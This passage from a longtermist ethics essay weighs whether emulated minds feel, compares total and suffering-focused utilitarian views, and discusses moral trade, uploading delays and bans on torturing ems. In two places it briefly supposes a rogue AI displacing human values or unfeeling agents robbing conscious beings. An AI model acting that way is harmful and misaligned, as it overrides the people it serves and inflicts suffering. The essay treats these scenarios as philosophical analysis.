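Whether ems feel affects how well these priorities fit together. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of em lives were terrible and the rest good, a feeling em was worth 8.9 on average on the total view and −10.1 on a view that gives suffering 20 times the weight. An unfeeling em is worth zero on both views, as is an em that nobody builds. Suppose ems will replace humans if humanity survives the next century. If the ems feel, the total view gives a very strong reason to prevent extinction before then, while the other view implies that the em era would be worse than nothing. If the ems feel nothing, neither view gives any reason to care whether the em era happens, although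 both can still give reasons to care about the people alive today.

Learning that ems on ordinary computers feel nothing would therefore settle one argument but start another, over whether to move the ems onto brain-like chips, where they would feel. Total utilitarians would want to move them, and people who give suffering 20 times the weight would want to prevent it.

This complicates research on consciousness. Both sides need to know which machines feel, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* includes theories of consciousness as well as preparations for living alongside digital minds. But anyone who learns how to build a worker that feels nothing also learns much about how to build one that feels. A suffering-focused funder might reasonably worry about paying for a discovery that others would use to create trillions of feeling minds. The research might also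 fail to show which machines feel. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, argues that a valid test for machine consciousness will stay out of reach for the foreseeable future, and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position.

Tomasik's anti-realism makes laboratory work even less decisive. If people choose how to apply the label "conscious", they can learn from experiments how an em works, but they still have to decide which workings to care about. On Vinding's view, whether an em is conscious is a fact to discover. He adds that some of the most robust ways to reduce suffering are probably worth pursuing whichever kinds of minds become most common. He also thinks campaigners should talk about artificial sentience in general, since people who doubt that digital computers can feel may otherwise dismiss the whole subject.

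### Is the future good on average?

Preventing extinction is a good way to help the long-term future only if that future is good on average. Tomasik estimates a 70 per cent chance that colonising space would increase suffering. As he explains, this estimate leaves out happiness, so a total utilitarian could accept it and still expect the future to be wonderful.

Tomasik has also accepted that, if one trades pleasure against pain as most people do, the future's expected happiness is between 2 and 50 times its expected suffering, though he thinks those trades are insane. If the ratio is 50, the future is good on average even for someone who then multiplies suffering by 20, but if it is 2, any weight above 2 makes the future bad. Much of the dispute about extinction therefore depends on this ratio, which nobody knows to within a factor of 25.

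Optimists can point out that violence, disease and poverty have declined, and that people generally want good lives for themselves and get better at achieving them as technology improves. Pessimists answer that the same technology produced factory farming. Both could be right if progress has mostly helped those with some power to demand it. Ems that feel would be better placed than pigs to make such demands, since they can talk, strike and vote, though a stolen copy can do none of these things. If ems feel nothing, beings that can't suffer hold most of the power to make demands, while some that can, such as animals and laboratory tissue, have none.

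A common reply to pessimism is that if humanity survives, people can stop spreading through space if they later realise it is a mistake, whereas extinction is final. Tomasik objects that this assumes future people would do the right thing. He expects that most humans who discovered a vast new source of computing power would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. The reply is weaker still if everyone has uploaded to hardware that doesn't produce consciousness. The ems could change course, but they would all be sure they were conscious, so they would see nothing to correct.

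A contributor to *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*, another discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether pessimists should become less certain of their values, or even adopt some of the majority's, if two-thirds of humanity still disagreed with them after thorough reflection. Tomasik agrees that a future in which everybody reflected carefully would be worth having, partly because people would then take any good argument for reducing suffering seriously. But he doesn't expect such a future, because historically the people who gained control have been those best at exerting power, and powerful agents may have little reason to care about weak ones.

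Tomasik's comparison with aliens also becomes less favourable to human expansion if humane values might not stay in charge. In the original comparison, human expansion caused half a unit of suffering and alien expansion a whole unit, so human expansion reduced expected suffering only if the chance of aliens coming exceeded 50 per cent. Suppose there is an even chance that competition or a rogue AI displaces human values and causes as much suffering as the aliens would. The expected suffering from human expansion is then 0.75 units, and the chance of aliens would have to exceed 75 per cent. For a civilisation of unfeeling ems that caused only a tenth of a unit if all went well, the threshold would rise from 10 to 55 per cent.

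*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* accepts that any strategy for the far future should take s-risks into account, but warns that people may take sceptical arguments too seriously and so delay or prevent human flourishing in space. On the total view, that could be an immense loss, and the pessimists haven't shown that the future is bad on average by that standard. They have a better case for Tomasik's advice to work on making the future more humane if it happens, rather than on making sure that it happens. Total utilitarians can support much of that work too, because a future with less torture is also better on their view.

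### Unfeeling workers and living beneficiaries

People with different values can often do better by trading than by fighting. In *Moral Trade*, Ord describes Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this without the deal, and each thinks it makes the world better.

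In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applies the idea to a struggle over the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the struggle has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove the suffering animals that the ecologists care least about, such as most insects, and to keep examples of everything else. If each side values this outcome at 60, both prefer the deal.

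An economy in which unfeeling ems work for living people is a promising compromise of this kind. It is also the one happy outcome in *P-zombie universe*. In the invented totals used earlier, it scored +85 on the total view and −5 on the absolute view. Total utilitarians would prefer feeling ems to serve the living, which scored +125 on the total view and −65 on the absolute view. Supporters of the absolute view would prefer a world of unfeeling ems alone, which scored zero on both. If each side had an even chance of getting its preferred outcome, the expected score would be 62.5 on the total view and −32.5 on the absolute view, so both sides do better with the compromise. Total utilitarians give up the ems' happiness, and supporters of the absolute view accept that living people will sometimes suffer.

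The terms depend on how strong each side is. If the total utilitarians had more than a 68 per cent chance of winning, a fight would have an expected value above 85 for them, so they would hold out for a better offer, perhaps one that allowed some conscious ems. Tomasik admits that bargains reflect power, whether or not that is fair. People who give priority to suffering are currently a small minority, so they would have to concede a lot.

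The compromise would also need protection from competition, because ems that kept their earnings might outgrow ems that spent them on human comfort. Bostrom is willing to have unfeeling workers, and says that even robots that owned property could benefit conscious beings if they made the world rich enough. Conscious beings could then own a smaller share of the wealth and still have more. He would rather tax unfeeling labour and subsidise conscious minds than ban unfeeling labour, so that unfeeling workers could still do the jobs where they were most useful.

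Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect conscious beings by itself. Unfeeling agents might rob them or get unfair laws passed, some conscious beings might lose interest in preserving conscious life, and everyone might leave others to pay for preserving it. A single country that taxed its unfeeling workers would fall behind its rivals. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control the process. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. Both sides would have to accept the risk that a power strong enough to enforce their bargain might break it.

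### Waiting before everyone uploads

Total utilitarians have a strong reason to delay any step that would leave no biological people. If the future will last a million years and each year is worth about the same, a 24-year delay loses about 1/42,000 of its value. They should accept the delay if it reduces the chance of a permanently unfeeling future by more than that, assuming the future would otherwise be good.

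Suffering-focused longtermists who think ems might feel gain time to find out whether they do before there are trillions of them. Those who are sure ems feel nothing give up more, because people who would have uploaded go on suffering in the meantime. In return, they mainly get protection in case they are wrong, and the trust of people whose cooperation they need for other things.

Longtermists would find it harder to agree on when the delay should end. Metzinger, in *Why we should worry about computer suffering*, calls for a ban on AI research until people can ensure that conscious machines won't have hellish lives. If McClelland is right that there is no test for consciousness, a ban with that condition might never end, and total utilitarians could lose nearly everything they hope for. A narrower agreement would let people upload as long as a large population of volunteers stayed biological.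 If uploading turned out to be a mistake, this wouldn't protect the people who had uploaded, but it would ensure that not everyone had done so.

### Banning the worst treatment

Rules against torturing ems should be the easiest thing to agree on. If 990 of 1,000 feeling ems have lives worth +10 and the other 10 have lives worth −100, their total is 8,900 on the total view. Safeguards that prevented all the terrible lives but left enough hardware for only 900 ems would raise the total to 9,000. A total utilitarian should therefore be willing to accept a population up to 11 per cent smaller in exchange for safeguards that worked perfectly.

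If less thorough safeguards reduced the number of terrible lives from ten to one, supporters of a threshold view might still think the economy shouldn't exist. But if they can't prevent that economy, one tortured em is far better than ten.

In an example from Tomasik, a robotics company trains its machines with a very effective method that makes them suffer. Campaigners want to ban the method, and after a long fight the legislature allows it only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need for it. The company gives up some profit, and the campaigners accept that some robots will still suffer. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Tomasik suggests that a painless method may sometimes do the same job. A system that rewards a discovery with pleasure might work about as well as one that rewards it with temporary relief from discomfort,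 in which case choosing the pleasant version would sacrifice almost nothing.

Someone who agrees with Pearce will think a law against torturing digital ems protects nobody. They could still support a law that covered every artificial system, because it would protect minds grown from living tissue.

### Where no bargain is available

The compromise over unfeeling workers works only if both sides agree that the workers feel nothing. Otherwise, Tomasik would think everyone else had agreed to use a trillion feeling beings as tools. Trade can't settle a disagreement like this, because each side thinks the other is wrong about what is being traded. At most, the two sides could give the ems some protection in case Tomasik is right.

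Some values also make people prefer a gamble to a fair share. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For this person, half the matter in the universe would produce only a quarter of the possible value, while an even chance of getting all of it would be worth half, so they would rather gamble than split the universe. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

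Sacred values are more common. Offering people money to give up something they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may exchange it for something else they hold sacred. Someone who believes it is always wrong to create a life of agony won't give up that principle for a share of the galaxy, but might accept a few more conscious ems in return for an absolute ban on torture. Nobody can make such an exchange with someone who insists on ending all experience, because everyone else would have to give up everything.

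Even factions willing to compromise may be too far apart to enforce an agreement. Tomasik calculates that a message from the far edges of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would take about 110 million years to reach a central congress and receive an answer. If the inhabitants of one galaxy broke their promise not to torture ems, they could destroy any inspectors long before anyone else noticed. He therefore thinks that agreement would be easiest before the first probes leave, and that each galaxy should contain members of every faction so that they can monitor one another.
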